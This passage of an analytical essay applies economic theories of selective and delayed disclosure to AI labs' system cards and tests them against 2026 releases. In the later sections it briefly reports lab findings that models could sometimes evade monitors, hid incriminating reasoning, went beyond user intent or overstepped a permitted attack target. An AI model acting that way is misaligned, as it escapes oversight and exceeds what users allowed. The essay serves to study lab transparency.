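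The pandemic made it possible to test whether precedent keeps healthy firms forecasting when they would rather stop, because firms could stop without penalty. In early 2020 so many firms withdrew their forecasts that investors attributed the withdrawals to general uncertainty, and share prices did not fall in response. *Do Firms Get “Stuck” Issuing Quarterly Earnings Guidance?* (Call, Melessa and Volant, 2024) tracks 180 firms that had forecast regularly before the pandemic and then suspended the practice. By the end of 2021, 110 had resumed and 70 had stopped for good, more than three times the usual rate of stopping.

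Before the pandemic, those 70 firms had met analysts' expectations less often than the others, and their investors had fixated more on quarterly results, so forecasting had benefited them less. Their shares outperformed over the 6 and 12 months after they stopped, whereas firms that stopped between 2010 and 2019 had underperformed afterward. Call and colleagues conclude that some strong firms had kept forecasting only because stopping would have looked bad. The group is small, and the pandemic changed much else about business, so the result could partly reflect something other than precedent. But exposure to COVID-19 did not explain which firms resumed forecasting, and the result is still the best evidence that precedent constrains firms with nothing to hide.

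A strong firm could in principle stop forecasting, accept a temporary fall in its share price and wait for good results to show its strength. Call and colleagues cite reasons managers avoid this, including the risk of a takeover while the shares are cheap and the effect on their own pay. A lab has a similar problem if a model stays competitive for only a few months, because a restriction that the regulator lifts after six months may cost it most of the model's sales.

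The pandemic lowered q in the silence formula. Investors thought it quite likely that a silent firm had no useful forecast, so they learned little from its silence. A similar shock could free many labs from their precedents at once. If every leading model came to score close to 100% on a test, or a government asked labs to stop publishing a class of cyber findings, a lab could drop the disclosure without looking as though it had something to hide. Some labs would then drop it because they could do so without suspicion, and outsiders could not tell which labs those were.

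A respected firm can also make it easier for others to stop giving earnings guidance. Chen and colleagues found that few firms stopped before January 2003. The number stopping peaked just after Coca-Cola's widely publicised announcement in December 2002, and at least 13 firms cited what other companies were doing. The precedent of giving guidance did not hold in the long run. According to Schwab's *What Is Guidance and How Should Investors React?*, the share of S&P 500 companies that gave quarterly earnings guidance fell from 50% in 2004 to 19% in 2024.

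The penalty may also be smaller than the theory predicts. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* finds that share prices do not fully reflect what a missing forecast implies. If professional investors with money at stake underreact to silence, readers of system cards probably do too. In the worked example, a regulator that underreacted might keep approving a lab that had stopped reporting.

### How far forecasts resemble capability tests

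An earnings forecast is easy to check because the firm reports its actual profit, in the same units, a few weeks or months later. A finding that a model cannot help someone make a weapon has no set date when it can be checked. An incident could prove the finding wrong, but even years without one would not confirm it.

Companies also issue the same kind of forecast repeatedly, so investors notice at once when one is missing. But capability tests change as models improve, and an old test may become useless once models pass it easily. A reader who finds a test missing from a system card has to decide whether the lab is hiding a bad result or has replaced the test with a better one. This ambiguity weakens the pressure on labs to keep disclosing what they disclosed before.

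Even checking forecasts against results works less well than one might expect. Call, Hribar and colleagues (2023), in *Corporate Managers’ Perspectives on Forward-Looking Guidance*, surveyed 357 managers in June 2021. Almost 90% of respondents were at least 70% confident that their results would fall within the range they first forecast, but results do so only about 30% of the time. Managers set forecasts low because they want to beat them. About 60% of respondents privately expected a result above the middle of their published range, and fewer than 7% expected one below it.

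A lab has a similar reason for caution if observers punish surprises more than bad news. It can declare early that a model may have crossed a threshold, and so avoid having to admit later that it was wrong. But a cautious danger rating may bring restrictions or expensive safeguards, whereas a cautious profit forecast does a firm little harm, so a lab seeking approval has a stronger incentive against caution.

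Disclosure also risks helping competitors more when it comes from a lab than from a firm. Only 13% of the managers who issued guidance worried that it would give competitors valuable information, because a forecast of total profit reveals little about how a firm earns it. A capability finding can reveal much more. For example, a rival might learn from a lab's warning that the lab is ahead. Labs therefore have better excuses for staying silent than firms do.

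The executives surveyed by Graham and colleagues also don't seem to have had regulators much in mind. Only 20.3% said they limited disclosure to avoid regulators' scrutiny, and 56.7% disagreed. Investors can respond to a missing forecast within days by lowering the share price slightly. A regulator that can only allow or restrict a release may do nothing until its belief passes the cutoff, and then respond severely. The corporate evidence therefore fits a lab's dealings with investors better than its dealings with regulators. It supports the claim that precedents exist and matter, but doesn't measure how strongly they bind labs.

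### Reputation in place of commitment

A precedent works only if the lab can prove what it discloses. When observers cannot check a report at the time, they may still believe it because of the lab's reputation. The calculations below use the running example again, this time with a series of separate risks, each with a 0.6 chance of being real.

Suppose the regulator thinks that the lab either always tells the truth or always says "clear", and gives a probability of r to the truthful kind. After a "clear" report, its belief that the model is dangerous is

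0.6 × (1 − r) ÷ (0.6 × (1 − r) + 0.4)

This is at most 0.4 if r is at least 5/9. A lab whose reputation r is below 5/9 gets no approvals by saying "clear".

In this simple model, if the truth comes out after each release, a "clear" report destroys the lab's reputation if it proves wrong and leaves it unchanged if it proves right, because either kind of lab would have issued a correct "clear" report. The lab can gain credibility only by publishing bad news about itself in a "flagged" report. In the survey by Graham and colleagues, 92.1% of executives gave a reputation for transparent reporting as a motive for voluntary disclosure, and releasing bad news was one way to earn it. One finance chief valued such a reputation for the flexibility it gave. A self-interested lab might even flag a model it cared little about so that the regulator would believe it about a more valuable one. One flag therefore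 should not settle whether the lab is honest.

The prospect of losing its reputation can keep a self-interested lab truthful. Suppose the regulator ignores the lab forever after the first "clear" that proves wrong. An honest lab wins approval 40% of the time. By lying about a dangerous model, it would gain one approval now and lose 0.4 of an approval at each later release. If the lab values each release at δ times the one before, honesty pays when

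0.4 × δ ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 1

or when δ is at least 5/7, about 0.71. The truth has to come out reasonably soon for this to work. Dai and colleagues mention the antidepressant Paxil, whose maker had concealed trial evidence that the drug could induce suicidal thoughts in teenagers. That emerged only through legal filings.

But even a patient lab with a full public record cannot reach the two-thirds approval rate that commitment would give it. The committed plan flags some dangerous models and calls the other dangerous ones "clear". Without commitment, the lab will flag a dangerous model only if calling it "clear" would lose at least as much in later approvals as it gained now. Each false "clear" must therefore bring a penalty that cancels its benefit, so the lab averages 40%, the same as if it had always been honest.

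To do better than 40%, the lab would need observers to tolerate some false reports but punish it for too many. Best and Quigley (2024), among other economists, have studied senders that cannot commit to a public test. Others have proposed that observers keep only a coarse summary of past behaviour, or run a statistical test such as calibration. In the running example, observers using a calibration test would check whether about 40% of the models reported as "clear" later prove dangerous. Only a run of misses would then count against the lab.

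### Counting how often a lab says "clear"

Observers may be able to discipline a lab even if they never learn the truth. *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) models a sender who watches a changing state and sends a message in each period. The sender never sees how the observer responds, and the observer never sees the state and can only count the messages.

In the running example, Jain's method divides the releases into long blocks and sets a quota for each message. In a block of 90 releases, the lab gets 60 "clear" reports and 30 "flagged" ones. Once the lab has used up one quota, the regulator treats any further reports of that kind as the other kind. The lab therefore gets exactly 60 approvals, or two in three, however it allocates its reports. Since it wants approval equally whether or not a model is dangerous, it has no reason to depart from the plan it would have chosen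 with commitment.

Towards the end of a block, the quota may require the regulator to knowingly approve a dangerous model that the lab has just flagged. Jain accepts this because it becomes rare in long blocks. If the lab follows its plan, the regulator has to override its report, in either direction, at about 20% of releases in blocks of 3, 7% in blocks of 30 and 2% in blocks of 300.

A regulator that always did what looked best at the time would never approve a flagged model, so the method would fail. Jain cites work by Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos, who require the observer to do what looks best after every possible history. In their model the risks are unrelated, and repetition does not help a sender that wants the same decision whatever the truth. The lab in the running example would again get no approvals. An agency with a written policy might stick to a quota despite an occasional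 bad decision, but a crowd of customers would not.

Observers can also check patterns across releases. In one of Jain's examples, the sender is supposed to repeat its previous message in every even-numbered period. If it ever doesn't, the observer ignores it from then on. This rule gives the observer a payoff of 7/3, compared with at most 2 from checking overall frequencies alone. Successive AI models often have much in common, so an observer could similarly question a lab that flagged one model and cleared a slightly improved version without explaining why. The earlier report would then directly limit what the lab can credibly say in the later one.

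### Whether a few releases a year are enough

Jain assumes that the state keeps returning to each of its possible values. But if a capability rises past a threshold and stays there, a lab's reports on that threshold can change from "clear" to "flagged" only once. Counting reports therefore makes sense only across many separate dangers, or for a danger that labs repeatedly fix and reintroduce.

Even then, a lab makes too few releases for an observer to detect cheating quickly. A lab following the committed plan says "clear" two thirds of the time, so it would say it eight times in a row about 4% of the time. At four major releases a year, an observer would need two years to become reasonably suspicious of a lab that never flagged anything. Subtler cheating, such as saying "clear" 75% of the time, would take far longer to detect. An observer would need about 190 releases, or more than 45 years,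 to have an 80% chance of catching it and only a 5% chance of falsely accusing a lab that follows the plan.

A system card contains many findings, so observers could judge a lab's record by counting findings instead of releases. This helps less than the number of findings suggests, because findings about the same model tend to be right or wrong together, and the lab chooses which to include. Observers could also pool the records of several labs, but each lab would then bear only part of the damage from its own false reports and have less reason to be honest. Neither approach works well if tests keep changing, because "clear" on this year's test may mean something different from "clear" on last year's.

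Labs could make their records more useful by keeping a few tests the same for several releases, and by running an old test alongside its replacement at least once. The precedents this creates might deter a lab, but they could also help it. Dai and colleagues show that a sender can get almost its full commitment payoff when the observer is nearly certain how many private tests it can run. A lab that published the same set of results at every release might persuade observers that it had no others. But they also find that if there is even a small chance of any number of private tests, another equilibrium exists in which the lab reveals everything and gets only its full-disclosure payoff. A consistent record gives the lab a chance of being believed, but observers may still demand everything it knows. The model covers only one round of disclosure, though Dai and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by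 Pei on a repeated game in which the sender discloses evidence that it generated itself.

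## Comparing the predictions with what labs have published

Labs have published system cards for only a few years and often change their tests, so the record is a weak check on the theory. The same behaviour can also have different explanations. If a lab publishes nothing about some danger, it may be following the minimal disclosure policy or hiding a bad result, or it may never have run the test. It therefore helps to work out what each theory predicts before looking at the record.

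| Theory | Expected pattern | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal disclosure | Little news while observers are content, more when one is close to acting against the lab | Alarming findings that a lab volunteers when nobody is about to act |
| Delayed reports | Bad news arrives a fairly steady time after the lab learns it | Bad news on release day, or delays that vary widely |
| Silence as bad news | Labs with good results publish them, and observers punish gaps | Gaps that draw no reaction |
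| Selective reporting | Mostly favourable results from tests the lab chose | Frequent unfavourable results |
| Precedent | Items stay once reported, and labs explain any they drop | Items that vanish without explanation or penalty |

The prediction of minimal disclosure is the hardest of these to check, because outsiders cannot see what a regulator believes or the cutoff at which it would act. The dates when governments acted are a rough substitute.

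### How much carries over to the next release

In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) give the most detailed count of what labs keep disclosing. They checked the documents for 41 model entries from 17 families against 24 yes-or-no requirements from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on their openness. The requirements all concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and cover matters such as where the data came from and how much computing power the developer used.

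Islam and Zaman then compared 24 pairs of adjacent releases. The later release met fewer requirements in 11 pairs, more in six and the same number in seven. Altogether, the later releases lost 38 disclosures and gained 28. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, even though the newer model's documents gained three items and lost three others.

Their scores also allow a rough test of precedent. Across the 24 pairs, the earlier releases met 173 requirements, and the later ones still met 135 of them (78%). The later releases met only 28 (7%) of the 403 requirements that the earlier ones did not meet. So disclosure tends to persist, but developers dropped more than one item in five at the next release, which is high if precedents bind tightly.

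Losses also varied widely across model families. Meta's Llama and Microsoft's Phi families together lost 18 of 37 disclosures, while the other eight families lost 20 of 136. The sharpest drop was from Llama 1 to Llama 2, when Meta stopped meeting seven of the ten requirements it had met before.

The gap between 78% and 7% does not prove that one disclosure causes the next, because some facts are easier to publish. Of the 41 entries, 37 gave the size of the training data, and none met the requirement on overlap between training and test data. Researchers studying company forecasts needed a natural experiment to separate these two explanations, and nobody has found one for AI releases.

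A "loss" in this study means only that the documents for the later model did not meet the requirement. It does not show that anybody withdrew a document or meant to disclose less, because the developer may have changed nothing and forgotten to say so.

More importantly, the study covers what developers disclose about pretraining for models with public weights, so it is only indirect evidence about how they disclose capability findings. Developers may keep quiet about their training data because they fear lawsuits, but that reason does not apply to a test of hacking ability. Outsiders can also test a downloadable model, so developers gain less by withholding a test result. The study is best read as evidence that disclosing something at one release does not ensure that a developer will disclose it at the next.

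Companies' scores on the index show a similar pattern. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last.

Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The 2025 edition was the first to change the original criteria, and it added four companies that all scored in the bottom half. Two of them, xAI and Midjourney, scored 14 each, while the other eleven companies in the index averaged about 45. The new criteria could account for some of the remaining fall, but the published averages do not show how much. The change in the companies' ranking is better evidence against a strong precedent, because all the companies faced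 the same new criteria, though these may have suited some of them better.

Labs seem to disclose more about safety results than about training data. In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers published safety comparisons between versions. Such a comparison is more useful than two separate system cards, because a lab can run the same test on both models under the same conditions. But the lab still chooses which tests and older models to include. The finding also covers a single point in time, so it doesn't show whether the six providers kept publishing comparisons from release to release.

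### What OpenAI kept, replaced and dropped

OpenAI often explained changes to its tests in its major 2026 releases. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) usually cite saturation, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that a test no longer separates them. For two models derived from GPT-5.5, OpenAI cited their similarity to GPT-5.5. It treated most of GPT-5.5's safety results as good proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, and it left results outside biology out of the card for its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

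| Model | Change in tests or reporting | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Used GPT-5.5's results, with separate tests in certain cases | Same underlying model |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Omitted results outside biology | Capabilities comparable to GPT-5.5's |
| GPT-5.6 | Kept a harder set of harmful-request tests that had replaced an older set; merged "hate" and "harassment" | Older set saturated; categories overlapped |
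| GPT-6 Astra | Kept the harder set; dropped two tests of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in other material | Dropped tests saturated |

OpenAI gave a reason each time it dropped or merged a test, as the theory of precedent predicts. But those tests all measured how safely the model behaves, not whether it has dangerous capabilities. Saturation on such a test means that the models always pass, which reflects well on the lab, so readers have little reason to be suspicious when the lab retires it.

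A score of 100% on a dangerous-capability test is bad news, at least for a regulator, because the model may be far past the level the test was built to detect, and the test can no longer reassure anyone. The lab then has to choose what to publish next. OpenAI's announcement page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, because the original no longer distinguished between models.

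A reader needs both scores. Someone who saw 100% at this release and 39% on a newer test at the next might think the capability had fallen. A lab could mislead people this way without publishing any false numbers. OpenAI put the alarming score at the top of its announcement, so it clearly was not trying to hide it. It was also using the page to advertise the model's cybersecurity skills to customers, for whom 100% is a selling point.

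Biology tests have changed too. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, lists eight. ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench concern laboratory procedures, and in several others the model predicts how proteins or viruses will behave. The GPT-6.2 card followed less than three weeks later. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) picks out three tests that Turner had not seen before.

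Of the three tests, Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. In EUREKA-Bench, the model invents methods for computational biology, which are graded separately for accuracy and novelty. In the third, an outside firm measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could complete alone. Bio-Probe's experiments are kept secret so that a model cannot have memorised the results, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

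OpenAI called Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench exploratory. In the GPT-6.2 card, it also separates the tests it uses to decide whether a model is at High or Critical from "additional informational assessments". A lab that drops an exploratory test after one release may have found it uninformative. But if the lab drops a test it used to set the danger rating, readers can no longer tell whether a new rating reflects a change in the model or in the method.

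Even when a lab keeps a test, its scores may be hard to compare across releases. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warned that policies, graders and datasets change, so readers should not directly compare its scores with earlier ones that it had left out of the new tables. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI had forecast how often that model would give disallowed answers in real use. By July its method had changed so much that it could not fairly check those forecasts, and it promised to make such checks a priority. A lab can build a reputation for accurate reports only if somebody compares them with what happened.

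### Whether bad news arrives late

The two highest danger ratings show no obvious delay. In July 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 High for cybersecurity and reported that two of the model's three versions could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets unaided. It rated its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, Critical on the day of its release, 3 September. A lab that reported each crossing two releases late would have waited until a later model to report the Critical rating.

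This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the public record would be the same if OpenAI's tests had failed to detect that GPT-5.6 had crossed a threshold. The committed lab's best plan relies on such misses. Critical status also came with obligations that would have been hard to hide. OpenAI concluded during development that Astra might reach that level, and it encrypted copies of the model, restricted its early internal use and paused work that did not meet the new rules.

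Results that no customer would want are more informative. OpenAI reported in the Astra card that the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, to reveal incriminating reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI had reported that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, and that its score on a test of avoiding accidental overwriting of users' data had fallen from 0.88 to 0.83. OpenAI would have left these results out if it published only favourable ones. It could still be leaving out its very worst results, because a lab doing so would publish these too, partly to make the rest of the card more believable.

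OpenAI did publish one awkward result late, when it announced Astra. The announcement described a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while Astra never did. In the GPT-5.6 card two months earlier, OpenAI had reported that the model overstepped more than its predecessor but at low absolute rates. The two statements are consistent because the earlier one was based on agentic coding tasks, while the later test was designed to provoke the behaviour.

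Still, the public learned the older model's worst figure only alongside the newer model's perfect one, when such news does a lab the least damage. OpenAI may have timed the disclosure for that reason, or the test may not have existed in July, since OpenAI built it in response to an incident involving the company Hugging Face. Knowing when OpenAI first ran the test on Sol would help to decide between these explanations, but a system card does not have to include that date.

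Google's Gemini 2.5 is a clearer example of delay. Stanford HAI reports that Google published the model card and technical report well after releasing the model, and that British lawmakers challenged the company over its earlier public promises. Meta published no technical report at all for Llama 4. Google's silence drew criticism, as the theory of unravelling suggests, but criticism from lawmakers is a much milder consequence than a regulator restricting a release.

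The best evidence for the prediction that labs disclose when an observer is close to acting comes from June 2026, when the US government was restricting releases. OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6's capabilities before launch and published a system card with the limited first release, so a regulator close to its cutoff got a great deal of information. But OpenAI had also published a card for GPT-5.5 in April, before the government intervened, so it would probably have published the GPT-5.6 card anyway. Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview, also in April, fits the minimal policy even less well, unless the observers that mattered were defenders whom Anthropic wanted to alarm.

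### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5, which labs usually keep secret (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that publication would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

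METR analysed the record two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The record covers 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, the loss fell by about 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

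If the break is real, outsiders learned of it about nine months late. In the meantime, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. This looks like delayed disclosure, but the delay varied between models, whereas in Ely's model it is steady. OpenAI published the figure for GPT-3.5 about four years after releasing the model, and the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra five days after release. It also published a figure for an internal model it had not released.

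Silence followed by full disclosure is closer to the plans that Orlov and colleagues, and Farhadi and Teneketzis, describe for an observer who can delay a permanent decision. In those plans, the observer waits because they expect the later disclosure. Few people were probably waiting for this disclosure. In a reply posted on 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) notes that labs rarely share such data.

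The predictions fit better if we assume OpenAI wanted its readers to support limits on AI development. Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on loss, and that no lab cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. By the autumn, several people in the industry were calling for slower development. News of rapid progress supports the case for limits, so OpenAI had a reason to disclose it while other labs and governments were considering them. On this reading, the lab released alarming news to get people to act, and did so when they were already close to acting.

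OpenAI's timing also fits a less public-spirited motive, the wish to impress investors. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that the record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. If OpenAI had published the figures in late 2025, investors would have seen that its base models had barely improved. By November 2026 the curve was falling steeply. We could learn which motive matters more only from what OpenAI does when the curve flattens again.

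The disclosure may also have revealed less than it appeared to. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that the break matches what people already knew. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March as the product of two years of research, and OpenAI was widely known to have struggled to scale up pretraining before that. The figures did quantify the change, which rumours had not. But if gw is right, they mostly confirmed what rivals had already worked out, and publishing them hurt OpenAI less than Pachocki's hesitation suggests.

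Loss also isn't quite a capability finding in the sense used for weapons or hacking, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and carry out tasks. OpenAI's products improved a great deal between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while the loss hardly moved. An observer who had seen every loss figure would have badly underestimated progress in those years, so OpenAI withheld little useful warning by not publishing them.

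The measurement also has problems. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces. This can alter the figures if nobody corrects for it, though a change in 2024 would not by itself create a break in 2026. The researcher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact. Zvi doubts this but notes that the sample of text was small.

On 30 November Zvi urged Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures. Four days later Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's in a chart that goes back to the first Claude model in 2023. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the chart also includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model is clearly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

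In Kocourek's patent race, once one firm has revealed its progress, the other stays silent for good. Anthropic instead published its figures within two weeks of its rival. Unravelling explains this better, because readers may suspect that a lab that stays silent after its rival has published has worse figures or more to hide. Anthropic may also simply have agreed with the proposal, as Kaplan wrote of being eager to work on shared measures. A single exchange between two labs is not enough to distinguish these motives. Readers will notice if either lab leaves out loss at its next major release, which they could not have done in October.

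### Ordinary reasons for leaving things out

Labs also omit findings for reasons that have little to do with persuasion. Outsiders can test these explanations because they imply predictions of their own.

Security is a better reason for withholding details than for withholding scores, because publishing the steps of an attack helps attackers, while publishing how often it succeeds usually does not. A lab with a real security concern can also show the material to vetted outsiders, as Anthropic did when it let METR read passages left out of a public report. Security is therefore a poor explanation when a lab withholds a plain score even from trusted evaluators.

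Cost should best explain omissions for models that closely resemble one already tested. GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 fit this prediction well. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5 with more computing power per answer, and OpenAI tested it separately where it judged that the extra power could materially change the risk. Omissions made to save money should not depend on what the lab expects to find. If they clustered just below danger thresholds, where one more test could raise the rating, cost would be a much less convincing explanation.

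Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities models need for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Even a candid lab would then publish fewer conclusive results, and an outsider who counted them would wrongly conclude that the lab had become more secretive.

A shortage of staff time should make reports late and faulty, whether the news is good or bad. The public change log of the Astra card contains some evidence of haste. Six days after release, OpenAI revised parts of its account of the model's alignment and removed a comparison chart that it thought was confusing. After nineteen days, it corrected scores on a medical test because it had set up the test incorrectly. None of these changes looks like concealment, but they do suggest that a finding missing on release day may just be unfinished,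 and that a fair audit should check again a month later.

Legal requirements make it hard to tell whether labs disclose to protect their reputations. California has required large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments since January 2026, so a lab that kept reporting through that year may only have been obeying the law. Comparing disclosures from before and after January would help, but federal intervention in June and Europe's new enforcement powers in August also changed what labs could gain by withholding information.

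California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but it is unclear which models those are. 机器之心 quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that in a single training run. The law also counts later training and major modifications, so their totals may still exceed the threshold. For any model that stays below it, a detailed system card would be evidence of voluntary disclosure or of pressure from some other source.

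### Findings that nobody outside can see

Outsiders cannot work out what labs withhold just by counting what labs publish. Suppose that 90 releases produced 60 "clear" reports and 30 "flagged" ones. A completely candid lab would have this record if 30 of its models were dangerous. A lab following the best plan from the running example would have the same record if 54 were dangerous and it had called 24 of those clear. An outsider could distinguish the two labs only by knowing how many models were really dangerous, which the reports were supposed to reveal.

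Missing results raise the same difficulty, because public documents seldom show how likely a silent lab is to have evidence. Labs' general statements help little with this. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that others could clearly confirm or refute.

The most direct remedy is for an outside body to hold complete test records, as Ding suggests. These records would not show whether a lab had avoided running a revealing test, so they would also need to include the testing plan, dated before the results came in. European regulators can already look for some hidden results by comparing a lab's confidential Model Report with its public summary. They could inform the public without revealing anything dangerous by publishing only the number of relevant results missing from the summary.

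Outside evaluators provide another useful record. SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with one layer of safeguards switched off and found that it rarely refused requests for help evading DNA order screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the public was probably never exposed to the weakness. But someone who tested only the finished model would not have known about it.

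An evaluator that tests several releases can also maintain a series of comparable results when a lab changes its own tests, though it still depends on the lab for early access. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model beat every earlier one on some of SecureBio's biology benchmarks. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio found mixed changes and no distinct jump.

Archived web pages can show what a lab removed or rewrote. Abraham and Bucknall used Internet Archive snapshots to reconstruct providers' earlier documents where the current ones had changed or were not enough. Later disclosures can show how long a lab withheld its results. OpenAI's loss record, for example, included previously unpublished figures for models going back to 2022. No comparable record exists for most dangerous-capability tests, and a lab would have to publish its old unreported results to create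 one.

Outsiders could also run the missing tests themselves, but Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers' terms of service either restrict benchmarking or prohibit some competitive uses in ways that could discourage it. Even a tester who went ahead could not confirm that the model on sale was the one the lab had tested, so a different score would not prove that the lab had hidden anything.
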